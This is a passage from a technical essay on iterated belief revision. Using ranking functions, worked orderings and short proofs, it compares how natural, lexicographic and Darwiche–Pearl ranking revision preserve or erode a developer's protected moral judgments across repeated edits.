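Darwiche and Pearl also defined a revision operator and proved that it satisfies C1 to C4. It uses ranking functions, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible worlds and higher numbers for less plausible ones. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true. Unlike a plain ordering, ranks show how much more plausible one world is than another.

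In Spohn's rule, each edit comes with a degree of firmness, d. The worlds that satisfy the edit move down together until the best of them has rank 0, and the violating worlds move together until the best of them has rank d. Darwiche and Pearl's operator, as usually stated, sets d at one more than the rank that the edit's negation already had. The violating worlds then simply rise by 1:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w

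κ′(w) = κ(w) + 1 if A is false in w

All the satisfying worlds move by one amount and all the violating worlds by another, so CR1 and CR2 hold. Violating worlds always rise and satisfying worlds never do, so CR3 and CR4 hold.

Let the firmness of *p* be the rank of the most plausible world where *p* is false, so that the system holds *p* whenever the firmness is above 0. Suppose the two worlds where *p* is false start at rank 5. The table below applies the operator to the two-panel sequence and gives each world's rank after each edit. It is a new calculation from the rule, not an example from Darwiche and Pearl.

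| Edit | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | Firmness of *p* | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | *p* |
| 1. If *p* then *q* | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | *p*, *q* |
| 2. ¬*q* | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | *p*, ¬*q* |
| 3. If *p* then *q* | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | *p*, *q* |
| 4. ¬*q* | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | *p*, ¬*q* |
| 5. If *p* then *q* | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | *p*, *q* |
| 6. ¬*q* | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | ¬*q*, no view on *p* |
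| 7. If *p* then *q* | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | ¬*p*, ¬*q* |

World 00 satisfies both committees' findings, so it never rises. Each of the two *p*-worlds violates one committee's finding and has just risen to rank 1 when the other committee reports. To return the best world satisfying the new finding to rank 0, the operator must lower every world that satisfies it by 1, including 00.

A developer who only checks whether the system holds *p* would notice nothing for five edits. After the sixth, the system no longer has a view on the rule, and after the seventh it rejects the rule. Checking the ranks would reveal the problem earlier, because full protection is already gone after the fifth edit, when 10 and 00 both have rank 1.

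Starting with a firmer belief in *p* delays its loss but does not prevent it. If the worlds where *p* is false start at rank n, with n at least 1, the system stops holding *p* after n + 1 edits and holds ¬*p* after n + 2. Each extra rank therefore delays the loss by one edit. Reaffirming *p* while the system still holds it adds one rank, so the developer would have to reaffirm the rule after every edit to keep it from weakening. Reaffirming it once per round, after both committees have acted, would not be enough.

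Whether this erosion is a fault depends on whether the repetitions carry new evidence. The committees' findings jointly contradict *p*, so if each repetition reports a new inquiry that reached the same result, a gradual loss of confidence in the rule seems reasonable, and natural revision seems too rigid because it does not lower that confidence. But if the developer is only reusing old training material, the operator is counting the same finding several times, and it cannot distinguish this case from the first.

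The calculation also shows that a state's ordering may not be enough to predict how long a judgment will last. A system that starts with the lower worlds at rank 1 and a system that starts with them at rank 5 both have the ordering 11 10 | 01 00, but the first rejects *p* after three edits and the second after seven. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) prove a more general point in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*. They construct an operator that satisfies all four postulates and a sequence of edits ¬*a*, *a*, ¬*a* in which the second edit restores the original ordering exactly, yet the third produces a different ordering than the first did. The postulates permit this because Darwiche and Pearl never specified everything that a state contains. The ordering is sufficient for natural, lexicographic and restrained revision, but it may not be for other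 operators.

### The dispute over C2

Critics have published counterexamples to all four postulates. Aravanis and colleagues cite Stalnaker against C1 and C2, Konieczny and Pérez against C2, and Hansson against C3 and C4. C2 has been the most controversial. One objection to it is very important for protected judgments because it concerns edits that introduce several pieces of information at once.

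Let *s* again be "charging patients for missed appointments is wrong". Suppose a system with no view on deception or on fees learns "*p* and *s*" in a single edit and later learns ¬*s*. Since ¬*s* contradicts "*p* and *s*", C2 requires the system to end up as if it had only learned ¬*s*. It therefore loses *p* as well, even though nobody has questioned the rule against deception. If we write each world as the value of *p* followed by the value of *s*, the four worlds start level, the first edit produces 11 | 10 01 00, and ¬*s* then leaves 10 and 00 tied at the top.

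Defenders of C2 can reply that an edit is a single piece of information, so anyone who finds a mistake in part of it has reason to distrust the rest. That seems right for the testimony of a witness who has lied about one detail, but wrong for a code of conduct with forty clauses, where an error about fees gives little reason to doubt the clause on deception.

A better reply is that the developer should have taught the two judgments separately. If the system learns *p*, then *s* and then ¬*s*, it keeps *p* under every operator that satisfies the postulates. Learning *p* places 10 above 00. Both worlds violate *s*, so CR2 preserves their order when the system learns *s*, and the system moves to 10 when it learns ¬*s*. CR2 is the same condition that destroyed *p* when the system learned both judgments as a package. The order of the lessons also matters. If *s* comes before *p*, the postulates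 no longer guarantee that *p* survives, which is the difficulty behind the red bird example.

Freund and Lehmann proposed a weaker version of C2 that applies only if the system rejected the later edit before the earlier one arrived. The system in the package example had no belief about fees at the start, so the weaker version does not apply to it directly. But *p* can still be lost, because the weaker version combined with AGM in their framework implies K∗9, and the edit ¬*s* then sends the system back to its defaults. It keeps *p* only if the defaults include *p*, whatever it has been taught since.

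*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends C2 by arguing that the intuitions behind it are captured by the long-disputed recovery axiom. This axiom concerns contraction, the removal of a belief, and requires that someone who removes a belief and then adds it back regain everything she lost in between. The paper argues against the supposed counterexamples to recovery but grants that they contain some insight worth keeping. The countermodel to CR2 above shows the appeal of the axiom, because the system should have returned to its earlier state after the developer withdrew the lesson about the deathbed. The package example counts against it, because there a later correction should cancel only part of what an earlier edit taught. C2 cannot distinguish full from partial cancellation, since it depends only on whether the two edits contradict each other.

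### Editing one value without touching the others

The complaint about the package example was that a correction about fees should not affect a judgment about deception. In 1999 Rohit Parikh generalized this into an axiom. Suppose that everything a system holds follows from two sentences that share no basic sentences, and that an edit uses only the basic sentences of one of them. The revision should then leave unchanged every belief that uses only the basic sentences of the other. The AGM postulates alone don't require this, but they are consistent with it.

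If a system has a view on everything, a single world occupies the top level of the ordering. This requirement then corresponds to a condition on the other worlds. If one world differs from the top world on certain judgments, and another differs on all of those and more, the first must be more plausible.

Peppas and colleagues proved that Parikh's axiom is inconsistent with each of C1, C2, C3 and C4, given AGM. Their proof used three basic sentences and one belief set. Aravanis and colleagues extended it to every belief set that splits into unrelated parts, in any language with finitely many basic sentences. For each such belief set, the axiom clashes with all four postulates in at least one state, and with C2 in every state.

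Two judgments are enough to show the clash with C2. Suppose a system wrongly rejects *p* and holds *s*, so its top world is 01, again with the value of *s* second. The developer teaches "*p* and *s*", and the system moves to 11. Then a committee decides that the fees are acceptable and teaches ¬*s*. Parikh's axiom requires the system to keep *p*, because the edit concerns only fees. C2 requires the system to respond as if it had never learned "*p* and *s*". Without that lesson it would have moved from 01 to 00, because the axiom would also have preserved its original rejection of *p*. C2 therefore returns the system to ¬*p*, so a correction about appointment fees restores an earlier mistake about deception.

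No operator that fully satisfies even one of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates can guarantee that every edit changes the value a developer means to change and leaves unrelated values alone. The results do not imply that every edit has side effects. The edits that produce the clash in these proofs all concern more than one subject at once, as "*p* and *s*" does.

The two requirements can be reconciled if each edit affirms or denies a single basic judgment. Lexicographic revision does this for a system that has a view on everything and an ordering that respects relevance. It moves the worlds that agree with the edit ahead of the rest and keeps the existing order within each group. Worlds with fewer departures from the new top world therefore still precede those with more, so the next edit on an unrelated subject will also leave the other judgments alone. Natural revision lacks this property. From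 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, the edit ¬*s* produces 10 | 11 | 01 | 00, and a further edit ¬*p* moves the system to 01, where it condemns the fees again. Natural revision can thus undo a correction on an unrelated subject, even though it kept *p* through the two-panel sequence, while lexicographic revision, which lost *p* there, can keep separate subjects separate.

One could also give up the Darwiche–Pearl postulates in favour of relevance. Aravanis and colleagues point out that Mukesh Dalal's operator satisfies Parikh's axiom but violates the postulates. Among the worlds that satisfy the edit, it chooses those that differ on the fewest basic judgments from some world that was on top before. It would solve the problem with the fees. But on the two-panel sequence, starting with 11 and 10 on top, it moves to 11 and then to 10. At the third edit, "if *p* then *q*", 11 and 00 are equally close, so the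 system holds neither *p* nor ¬*p*. The fourth edit, ¬*q*, then makes it hold ¬*p*. Parikh's axiom doesn't prevent this because the third edit mentions *p*.

The axiom also defines "unrelated" narrowly, as sharing no basic sentences. The rule against deception and the judgment about fees therefore count as unrelated even for someone who bases both on respect for patients. If she came to doubt that basis, she would have reason to reconsider both, but an operator that kept them strictly apart would not reflect the connection unless an edit stated it.

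## Natural revision: changing the ordering as little as possible

Natural revision makes the fewest changes to the ordering of any operator that satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Boutilier (1992) motivated it in *Sequences of Revisions* by objecting that AGM limits changes to beliefs but allows a system to lose nearly all the priorities behind them. People who give up a belief don't usually change their minds about the relative importance of most others. He argued that a rule for repeated revision should therefore keep as much of the old ordering as the AGM postulates allow.

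Natural revision therefore moves only the most plausible worlds satisfying the edit, which AGM requires at the top, and leaves the others in their old order. In the standing example, the edit ¬*q* turns 11 10 | 01 00 into

10 | 11 | 01 00

which is the ordering of System X. The four worlds form six pairs, and the edit changes the ranking of only one of them, by putting 10 above 11. Every AGM operator has to make that change, because 10 must be alone at the top. System Y had changed three pairs.

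Chandler and Booth (2019) show in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are the only three operators that satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and a short list of further conditions, which is a reason to compare natural revision with the other two. The main further conditions require that how two worlds outside the new top level compare after an edit depends only on how they compared before and on which of them satisfy the edit.

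### Conditional beliefs and the postulate (CB)

Natural revision can also be described by the conditional beliefs it preserves. Boutilier relied on the Ramsey test, under which a system accepts "if B, then C" exactly when it would believe C after the edit B. Suppose the system makes an edit A and then rejects B. No B-world is on the top level, and the B-worlds have kept their old order, so the system accepts "if B, then C" exactly when it did before. If it doesn't reject B after the edit A, the best B-worlds are on the new top level. It then accepts "if B, then C" exactly when it used to accept "if A and B, then C", as the AGM postulates require of every operator. Boutilier concluded that natural revision preserves as many conditional beliefs as AGM permits. After the edit ¬*q*, for instance, the system still accepts that if the rule and the deathbed case stand or fall together, the rule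 is right, whereas System Y lost that conditional.

Booth and Meyer characterise natural revision by adding one postulate to AGM:

(CB) If ¬B ∈ Bel(S ∗ A), then Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B) = Bel(S ∗ B)

Under (CB), if the system rejects B after the edit A, then teaching it B next has the same result as if it had never learned A. C2 is a special case that cancels the earlier edit only when the two edits logically contradict each other, while (CB) cancels it whenever the later edit conflicts with anything the system holds at that point.

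Rott (2007), in *Bounded Revision*, calls the operator conservative revision and describes two cases for a pair of successive edits. If the later edit is consistent with everything the system holds after the earlier one, the system holds what it would have held after learning both in a single edit. Otherwise, it holds what it would have held after the later edit alone. Boutilier extended this to sequences of any length. For every sequence, revising the original state once by some single sentence would have produced the same beliefs.

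### Why a fully protected judgment survives

Natural revision kept the rule *p* through the two committees' findings, by these steps:

Start: 11 10 | 01 00

After "if *p* then *q*": 11 | 10 | 01 00

After ¬*q*: 10 | 11 | 01 00

After the first finding, the system believes *p* and *q*. The second finding contradicts *q*, so (CB) applies and the system responds as if the first committee had never reported. It keeps *p*, accepts ¬*q* and drops "if *p* then *q*". Further repetitions only swap worlds 11 and 10 in the ordering, so the worlds where *p* is false stay ranked below both.

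If *p* is "the creature is red" and *q* is "it is a bird", these orderings also describe the beliefs of the visitors to the wildlife park. Under natural revision, the visitors still believe that the creature is red, which is the verdict Booth and Meyer favour in that example.

The lower levels matter here even though current beliefs don't depend on them. Boutilier compares natural revision with an operator he calls paranoid revision, which keeps only two levels, one for the worlds that fit the current beliefs and one for all the rest. Given the same sequence, paranoid revision moves to 11 | 10 01 00 and then to 10 00 | 11 01, where the system neither accepts nor rejects the rule. The first step put 10 on the same level as the worlds where *p* is false, so nothing in the state ranked 10 above 00 at the second step.

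The result for the two committees holds generally:

**If *p* is fully protected and every edit in a sequence is compatible with *p*, then under natural revision *p* is still fully protected after every edit, however long the sequence.**

*Proof.* Let A be the next edit. It is compatible with *p*, so it is true in some *p*-world. Every *p*-world is more plausible than every world where *p* is false, so the most plausible A-worlds are all *p*-worlds, and these are the only worlds that move. Now take any *p*-world *v* and any world *w* where *p* is false. If *v* moved, it is on the top level and *w* is not. If *v* did not move, neither world did, so *v* is still above *w*. Either way *v* ranks above *w*, so *p* is fully protected when the next edit arrives, and the same argument applies again. ∎

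The edits can contradict one another. However many there are, the judgment *p* stays as protected as it was at the start, as long as no single edit contradicts it. The first edit that contradicts *p* ends this guarantee, and teaching *p* again afterwards can restore the judgment without restoring its full protection.

The theorem also assumes that *p* is fully protected at the start. Natural revision preserves that status but makes it hard to acquire. If a developer reaffirms *p* in the fragile ordering 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, where the system holds *p* without full protection, nothing changes, because the most plausible *p*-worlds are already at the top. Boutilier proved that revising by a sentence the system already holds leaves the whole ordering unchanged, so repeating the reaffirmation doesn't help either.

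There is a way round this, though it is laborious. The developer can teach "*p* and not *q*", which lifts 10 to the top, and then teach *q* again:

10 | 11 | 01 | 00, and then 11 | 10 | 01 | 00

The system holds the same judgments as before, and *p* is now fully protected. To achieve this, the developer had to make the system drop its verdict on the deathbed case and then adopt it again. With ten basic judgments instead of two, *p* is true in 512 worlds, and in the worst case nearly all of them would have to be ranked most plausible, one at a time.

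### The red bird and the lost lesson

Darwiche and Pearl argued against natural revision with the red bird example, which Booth and Meyer retell. After the expert says the animal is not a bird, the observers should still believe that it is red, since the expert said nothing about its colour. But they believed it was a bird before the expert spoke, so (CB) applies and they must respond to the expert as if they had never seen the colour.

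A moral judgment can disappear in the same way. Suppose a system believes that all its users are adults and has no view on whether mocking a user's religion is wrong. Its developer teaches it that such mockery is wrong. Later it learns that some of its users are minors. Write each world with the value of "all users are adults" first and "mocking a user's religion is wrong" second:

Start: 11 10 | 01 00

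After the lesson on mockery: 11 | 10 | 01 00

After learning that some users are minors: 01 00 | 11 | 10

The system no longer has any view on mockery. The lesson changed the order of 11 and 10, the two worlds in which all users are adults. It left 01 and 00 tied because neither was among the most plausible worlds at the time. They are still tied when the news about minors makes them the most plausible.

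The lesson still has an effect, however. If the system learns that the report about minors was mistaken, 11 returns to the top and the system condemns mockery again. In effect, it has learned that mocking a user's religion is wrong provided that all users are adults. Nobody taught it that condition, which removes the judgment just when the users include children.

Even a developer who foresaw this could not prevent it by adding the sentence "if some users are minors, mocking a user's religion is wrong". Read as "not A, or B", that sentence is already true in 11, so the system already holds it and adding it changes nothing.

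A single revision can undo many lessons. Suppose the system learns a hundred things and believes after each of them that all its users are adults. Every world that moved to the top was then a world with only adult users, and the worlds with minors kept their original order. When the system later learns that some users are minors, it therefore holds exactly what it would have held if that had been the first edit. In general, when a belief held throughout is overturned, the system loses every lesson learned in the meantime, unless it would have reached the same judgment without the lesson.

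The order of teaching therefore matters. If the system learns about the minors first and about mockery second, it moves to 01 00 | 11 10 and then to 01 | 00 | 11 10, and it holds both. Boutilier described this pattern in 1992, distinguishing routine edits, which fit the current beliefs fairly well, from radical ones, which overturn them. He loosely compared radical edits to Thomas Kuhn's paradigm shifts in science. A radical edit followed by a routine one leaves both in place, but in the opposite order the routine one has no special protection. He presented this as a consequence of the model rather than a fault. It is a serious limitation for someone maintaining a system over several years, because they can't arrange for all the radical edits to come first.

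### How weak a new judgment is, and whether that is a fault

Rott states the criticism in terms of entrenchment. Conservative revision always gives new evidence the lowest entrenchment a belief can have, so the evidence is lost as soon as it conflicts with another piece of evidence. In the ordering, if the system did not hold A before the edit, A was false in some of the worlds on the old top level. After the edit, those worlds are on the second level. A therefore first fails there, and no judgment that a system holds can fail sooner.

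Natural revision treats recent information rather oddly. A new edit overrides every belief that conflicts with it, however old or firmly held. Once the system has accepted the edit, however, no belief it holds is less entrenched. The next edit then overrides whatever conflicts with it, and the system gives the previous edit no weight if there is a conflict. Rott has called this temporal incoherence. In his view, if more recent information deserves more weight, it should be systematically more entrenched.

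An example in Boutilier's own report supports the same point. Someone testing a machine gets a result suggesting that component A is faulty, then another suggesting that the fault is in B instead. Boutilier says that in many such cases the first observation should not be discarded, because it may affect how the second is incorporated. But under (CB) the first result has no effect on what the tester concludes from the second, because the second contradicts what she believes by then.

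The main defence of natural revision is that it does what a principle of minimal change requires. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) derives the operator from the principles of changing one's mind as little as possible and believing whatever is not contradicted. On this account, natural revision accepts new information only under current conditions. If the information contradicts current beliefs, those conditions extend to less and less likely situations until they include one where the information could be true.

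Sometimes that restriction is right. In an example from Liberatore, a hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman reported seeing a red bird in a thicket. The hunter finds no bird there, so he sensibly stops believing in the red one. The same can happen with moral lessons. Suppose that, because all the system's users were adults, the developer had taught it that coarse jokes are acceptable. When the system learns about the minors, it ought to drop that permission, and natural revision makes it do so. The orderings are the same as in the mockery case, but the reason for the lesson is different, and a ranking of worlds over these two sentences doesn't record that reason.

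Chandler and Booth give a more technical argument that starts from the Levi identity, a classical account of single revisions on which accepting A means first withdrawing ¬A and then adding A. They show that anyone who accepts two plausible extensions of this account to sequences of revisions must identify rational revision with natural revision. This could count in favour of natural revision, but someone convinced by the red bird example can equally conclude that one of the extensions is wrong.

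Minimal change alone seems too weak a reason to justify natural revision's result in the mockery case. Ranking 01 above 00 when the system learns that mockery is wrong would change the order of only one more pair of worlds, and none of the system's beliefs favoured 00. Booth and Meyer formalise this idea as postulate (P): if B alone would not make the system reject A, then the system holds A after learning A and then B. Learning about the minors would not by itself have made the system approve of mockery, so (P) requires the system to keep believing that mockery is wrong. Natural revision violates (P), and Booth and Meyer propose replacing it with restrained revision, which breaks such ties.

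Rott's own remedy, bounded revision, lets whoever makes the edit choose how firmly the system accepts it. Each edit comes with a reference sentence, and the operator promotes the worlds satisfying the edit, from the most plausible down, for as long as the reference sentence is true in them and one level further. With a contradiction as the reference sentence, this is natural revision. If the developer teaches the lesson on mockery with "all users are adults" as the reference sentence, the ordering becomes

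11 | 01 | 10 | 00

and the lesson survives the news about minors. But 01 now ranks above 10, so the belief that all users are adults has lost its full protection. That hardly matters for a belief about who the users are. If the older belief were the rule against benevolent deception, the developer would have secured a new judgment by weakening the one that natural revision keeps safe.

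## Lexicographic revision: the latest edit outranks everything earlier

In bounded revision, the reference sentence limits how many of the worlds satisfying an edit move up. If the reference sentence is a tautology there is no limit, and the result is lexicographic revision, which Rott calls moderate revision. All the worlds that satisfy the edit move above all those that violate it, with the old order kept within each group. In symbols, after an edit A,

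v ≤′ w if and only if A is true in v and false in w, or A has the same value in both and v ≤ w.

Abhaya Nayak developed the operator in the early 1990s, although Booth and Meyer find the idea in Spohn's 1988 work. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Nayak argued that a revision must produce a new entrenchment relation as well as a new belief set, because the next revision needs an entrenchment relation to guide it. His general method revises one entrenchment relation by another. Revision by a single sentence is the simple case in which the incoming relation has only two levels.

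### Recalcitrance

Nayak and his colleagues also supplied the postulate that sets the operator apart:

(Recalcitrance) If A and B are consistent with each other, then A ∈ Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B)

Under lexicographic revision, an edit survives the next edit unless the two contradict each other. This corresponds to an ordering in which, after an edit A, every world where A is true ranks strictly above every world where A is false, which is the definition of full protection. Every edit is therefore fully protected as soon as the system accepts it, whereas natural revision gives it the lowest entrenchment a belief can have. With lexicographic revision, the lesson on mockery would have survived the news about minors.

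**An operator that satisfies the AGM postulates also satisfies C1, C2 and Recalcitrance exactly when it is lexicographic revision.**

*Proof.* Lexicographic revision satisfies all three by its definition. For the converse, take any two worlds *v* and *w* and an edit A. If A is true in both, C1 preserves their order, and if A is false in both, C2 does. Suppose A is true in *v* and false in *w*, and let B be the sentence true in those two worlds only. B is consistent with A, so by Recalcitrance the system holds A after learning A and then B. Only *v* can then be among the most plausible B-worlds, which means that *v* ranks above *w*. This covers every pair of worlds, so only one ordering is possible. ∎

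Lexicographic revision satisfies C3 and C4 because it ranks all A-worlds above all other worlds, whatever their earlier order. Booth and Meyer point out that it reorders more pairs of worlds than any other operator satisfying the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. They object that, under Recalcitrance, whether the first of two successive edits survives depends only on the logical relation between them, regardless of the system's earlier state.

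An example from Booth and Chandler shows why that influence can matter. Someone hears that a woman is a professional archer, and then that she missed a target five yards away. He may well conclude that she is not a professional after all. If he had first heard that she was a professional archer without her glasses on, he could reasonably have kept believing she was a professional. Under lexicographic revision, he keeps that belief in both cases, because a professional can miss. Booth and Chandler use the example against two more general principles, both of which lexicographic revision satisfies. The example also shows that an edit can be compatible with a judgment *p* and still be good evidence against it.

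### What a whole sequence of edits does

*Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) states a rule for comparing two worlds after many lexicographic revisions, in a system that begins with all worlds equally plausible. The latest edit that is true in one world and false in the other decides the comparison, and the world where it is true is more plausible. If no edit separates the two worlds, they remain equally plausible. If the system begins with some other ordering, that ordering decides between worlds that no edit separates.

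The formula follows from applying the definition repeatedly. If the last edit separates two worlds, it determines their order. Otherwise they keep their previous order, which depends in the same way on the edit before last, and so on back to the start. The operator is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

There is a simple procedure for finding out what the system holds after a long sequence:

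1. Keep the latest edit.
2. Work backwards through the earlier edits, keeping each one that is consistent with all those kept so far and skipping the others.
3. Of the worlds where all the kept edits are true, take those that were most plausible in the starting ordering.

The system holds whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds. A developer who knows the starting ordering can therefore work out the system's current state from a dated list of edits. Liberatore notes that such lists are the most compact of the four common ways to record a plausibility ordering.

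This procedure gives the initial moral judgment the lowest priority. In the standing example, teaching *p* to a system that ranks all worlds equally produces the starting state 11 10 | 01 00. The rule against benevolent deception therefore has the same standing as the oldest edit, and every later edit outranks it. Full protection at the start only means that *p* decides between worlds that the later edits rank equally.

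This can matter after only two revisions, as in the example of the two committees. The first finding, "if *p* then *q*", changed the starting state to 11 | 01 00 | 10, and the second, ¬*q*, changed that to 00 | 10 | 11 | 01.

After the first finding the system still holds *p*, so a test of its judgments would show no harm. But 01 and 00, the worlds where the rule is false, have moved above 10, the world that keeps the rule and exempts the deathbed. After the second finding, the top-ranked world must be either 00 or 10. Since 00 now ranks above 10, the system rejects the rule.

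Rott's formula for two successive edits explains the result. If the edits are consistent with each other, the system ends up with the beliefs it would have had after learning both in a single edit. Otherwise, it ends up with the beliefs it would have had after the later edit alone. The two findings are consistent with each other and together imply ¬*p*, so lexicographic revision treats them as a single edit that denies the rule, even though a supporter of the rule could accept each one on its own.

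Other pairs of compatible edits do more damage. Suppose the first committee had found that anyone who accepts the rule must exempt the deathbed, and the second that anyone who accepts the rule must not exempt it:

After "if *p* then not *q*": 10 | 01 00 | 11

After "if *p* then *q*": 01 00 | 11 | 10

Every world where the rule is false now ranks above every world where it is true. Neither committee said the rule was wrong, yet its denial now has the full protection that the rule had two edits earlier. No single edit compatible with ¬*p* can restore the rule. Under natural revision, the same two findings would have left *p* fully protected.

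Lexicographic revision's result here is defensible. If both committees are right, the rule is wrong, and anyone who accepted both findings and kept the rule would contradict herself. Natural revision avoids the contradiction by discarding the first finding when the second arrives. Lexicographic revision can combine findings made at different times, which suits an inquiry that proceeds in stages.

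Lexicographic revision doesn't count how often a finding recurs, however. Liberatore proves that an edit makes no difference to the ordering if the same edit or its negation comes later. Fifty rounds of the two committees' reports therefore leave the system with the same ordering as one round. Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator counted reused training material as new evidence. Lexicographic revision can't do this, but it also gives no extra weight to real corroboration. Booth and Meyer consider a case of the same form, in which *p* comes first and many repetitions of "if *p* then *q*" and ¬*q* follow. If each pair comes from a different source, they think it clearly unreasonable to keep *p*, but they are much less sure of this if all the pairs come from one source. Lexicographic revision rejects *p* after the first pair in both cases.

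The starting ordering can also lose all its influence. If the developer teaches *q* and then *p* ↔ *q*, the result is

11 | 00 | 01 | 10

whatever the ordering was before. A system that began by firmly rejecting the rule would now be in the same state as one that began by fully protecting it. This happens because the two edits between them separate every pair of worlds, so there are no ties left for the starting ordering to break. With ten basic judgments and 1,024 worlds, ten suitable edits are enough. Liberatore shows that further edits can never restore the lost influence. He also shows that checking whether the oldest edit still matters is coNP-complete even in a list of two, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

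### Restating the protected judgment

A developer who uses lexicographic revision can't rely on the protection that *p* had at the start, but restating *p* is very effective. In the fragile ordering 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, where reaffirmation did nothing under natural revision, a single lesson in *p* now produces

11 | 10 | 01 | 00

and *p* is fully protected. The lesson would do the same straight after an edit that denied *p*. How long the judgment then lasts depends on the edits that follow:

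**The system holds *p* as long as the edits since its last restatement are jointly consistent with *p*.**

*Proof.* Work backwards from the latest edit. The edits made since the restatement are consistent with one another, so the procedure keeps them all. It then reaches *p*, which is consistent with them, and keeps it too. *p* is therefore true in every world that remains. ∎

Joint consistency is sufficient for survival but not necessary. If the developer teaches *p*, then *q*, then ¬*q*, the last two edits contradict each other, so the procedure skips *q*, but it still keeps *p*. The rule *p* survives exactly when it is consistent with the later edits that the procedure keeps. Otherwise, those edits imply ¬*p*, and the system rejects the rule. Nothing before the last restatement of *p* affects whether it survives.

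Suppose the developer restates *p* at every third edit. The table shows two schedules that start from the state 11 10 | 01 00. Each has two reports from each committee and two restatements of the rule.

| Edit | Committees alternate | Held afterwards | Reports grouped by committee | Held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If *p* then *q* | *p*, *q* | If *p* then *q* | *p*, *q* |
| 2 | ¬*q* | ¬*p*, ¬*q* | If *p* then *q* | *p*, *q* |
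| 3 | *p* | *p*, ¬*q* | *p* | *p*, *q* |
| 4 | If *p* then *q* | *p*, *q* | ¬*q* | *p*, ¬*q* |
| 5 | ¬*q* | ¬*p*, ¬*q* | ¬*q* | *p*, ¬*q* |
| 6 | *p* | *p*, ¬*q* | *p* | *p*, ¬*q* |

When the committees alternate, the system rejects the rule every time the second committee reports and recovers it one edit later. A developer who tested the system only after each restatement would always find the rule in place, but before each restatement the hospital's advisory system would have been telling staff that benevolent deception is acceptable. When the developer groups the reports and restates the rule just as often, the system never loses the rule, because no two findings that jointly contradict it fall between restatements.

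If every edit is compatible with *p*, Recalcitrance guarantees that the system always holds *p* as long as the developer restates it after each edit. She can get the same guarantee with less work by checking, before each new edit, whether that edit and those made since the last restatement would jointly contradict *p*. If they would, she restates *p* first. *p* is then fully protected, and it survives the new edit because the two are compatible.

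Under this policy, the committees' findings still conflict with the rule, but the system gives up one of the findings instead of the rule. That is an improvement only if the rule should outrank the findings, and restating the rule provides no new evidence that it should.

### When later edits deserve priority

The main argument for lexicographic revision is that newer information is often better, because observers get closer to what they are looking at and later investigators can read what earlier ones wrote. The Success postulate already gives the latest edit priority over everything else. Booth and Meyer describe lexicographic revision as extending this preference to the whole history, so that each edit outranks all earlier ones. This avoids the temporal incoherence that Rott found in natural revision. Rott still considers lexicographic revision too radical, because it ranks even the least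 plausible world satisfying the edit above every world that violates it.

Booth and Meyer's wildlife park example shows how much the source of information matters. Lexicographic revision makes the visitors conclude that the creature was never red, although they saw its colour plainly and had only a local's word that a red creature must be a bird.

Booth and Meyer then alter the story. The creature only seems to be red, the person beside the visitors is an expert on birds, and someone standing closer reports that it is not a bird. The visitors can now reasonably trust the two later statements and conclude that the creature isn't red. They learn the same three sentences in the same order in both stories, so no rule based only on the content and order of the edits can give the right answer in both.

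In another of their examples, a teacher believes that one of the boys in her class won a mathematics competition. She interviews the boys in turn, and each says that the winner was either himself or one of the girls. Each statement is compatible with her belief that a boy won, but if there are at least two boys, the statements together imply that a girl won. Lexicographic revision gives that answer. Under natural revision, she concludes after each interview that the boy she just spoke to won, so she ends up naming the last one, which seems absurd.

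The competition has a moral counterpart. Suppose several advisers tell the system why deceiving people for their own good is wrong, if it is wrong at all. One says the only possible reason is that it violates autonomy, another says the only possible reason is that it destroys trust, and so on. Together, their statements imply that the rule against such deception is mistaken, and lexicographic revision draws that conclusion. This seems much less convincing than in the competition, where each boy knows whether he won, so the teacher has good reason to accept every statement. The advisers can't all be right about the rule's only possible ground, and people often agree that something is wrong while disagreeing about why. The sensible response is to doubt the advisers' claims about the grounds before doubting the rule.

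Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, suggest that Recalcitrance arguably suits only an agent with full confidence in new evidence. A developer who retrains a system every few months rarely has that much confidence in an edit to the system's values. One edit may come after another because a committee met late or a complaint happened to arrive that month, so an edit's date is weak evidence of its quality.

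Under lexicographic revision, systems taught the same statements in different orders can end with different moral judgments. Suppose a developer teaches a moral rule *p*, the conditional "if *p* then *q*", and ¬*q*, each once, where *q* is the claim that the rule applies at a deathbed. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, and lexicographic revision always gives up whichever came first. If *p* came first, the system rejects the rule. If the conditional came first, the system keeps the rule but exempts the deathbed. If ¬*q* came first, the system keeps the rule and applies it at the deathbed too.

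The alternative is to rank edits by something other than their dates. In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2014) give every observation a number for its reliability. When observations conflict, their method discards as few as necessary to restore consistency and gives priority to keeping the most reliable. One way to assign the numbers is to favour recent observations. They adopt this approach for convenience, stress that it is only a convention, and note that others have criticised it.

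If *p* is ranked first, ¬*q* second and the conditional third, this method keeps the rule and the exception, whatever order the developer teaches the three lessons in. If the conditional and ¬*q* are both ranked above *p*, it rejects the rule, again in any order. But someone has to supply the ranking and defend it. If the developer ranks *p* first only because it was in the original code of conduct, favouring the oldest judgment is no better justified than favouring the newest, as lexicographic revision does.

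## Restrained revision: older rankings stand and new edits break ties

Natural revision keeps a fully protected judgment through any number of compatible edits, but it easily loses new lessons. Lexicographic revision protects each new lesson but weakens older judgments. Booth and Meyer proposed restrained revision to avoid both problems. Like every AGM operator, it moves the most plausible worlds satisfying an edit to the top. Among the other worlds, it keeps every existing ranking and uses the edit only to break ties.

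### Independence and the admissible operators

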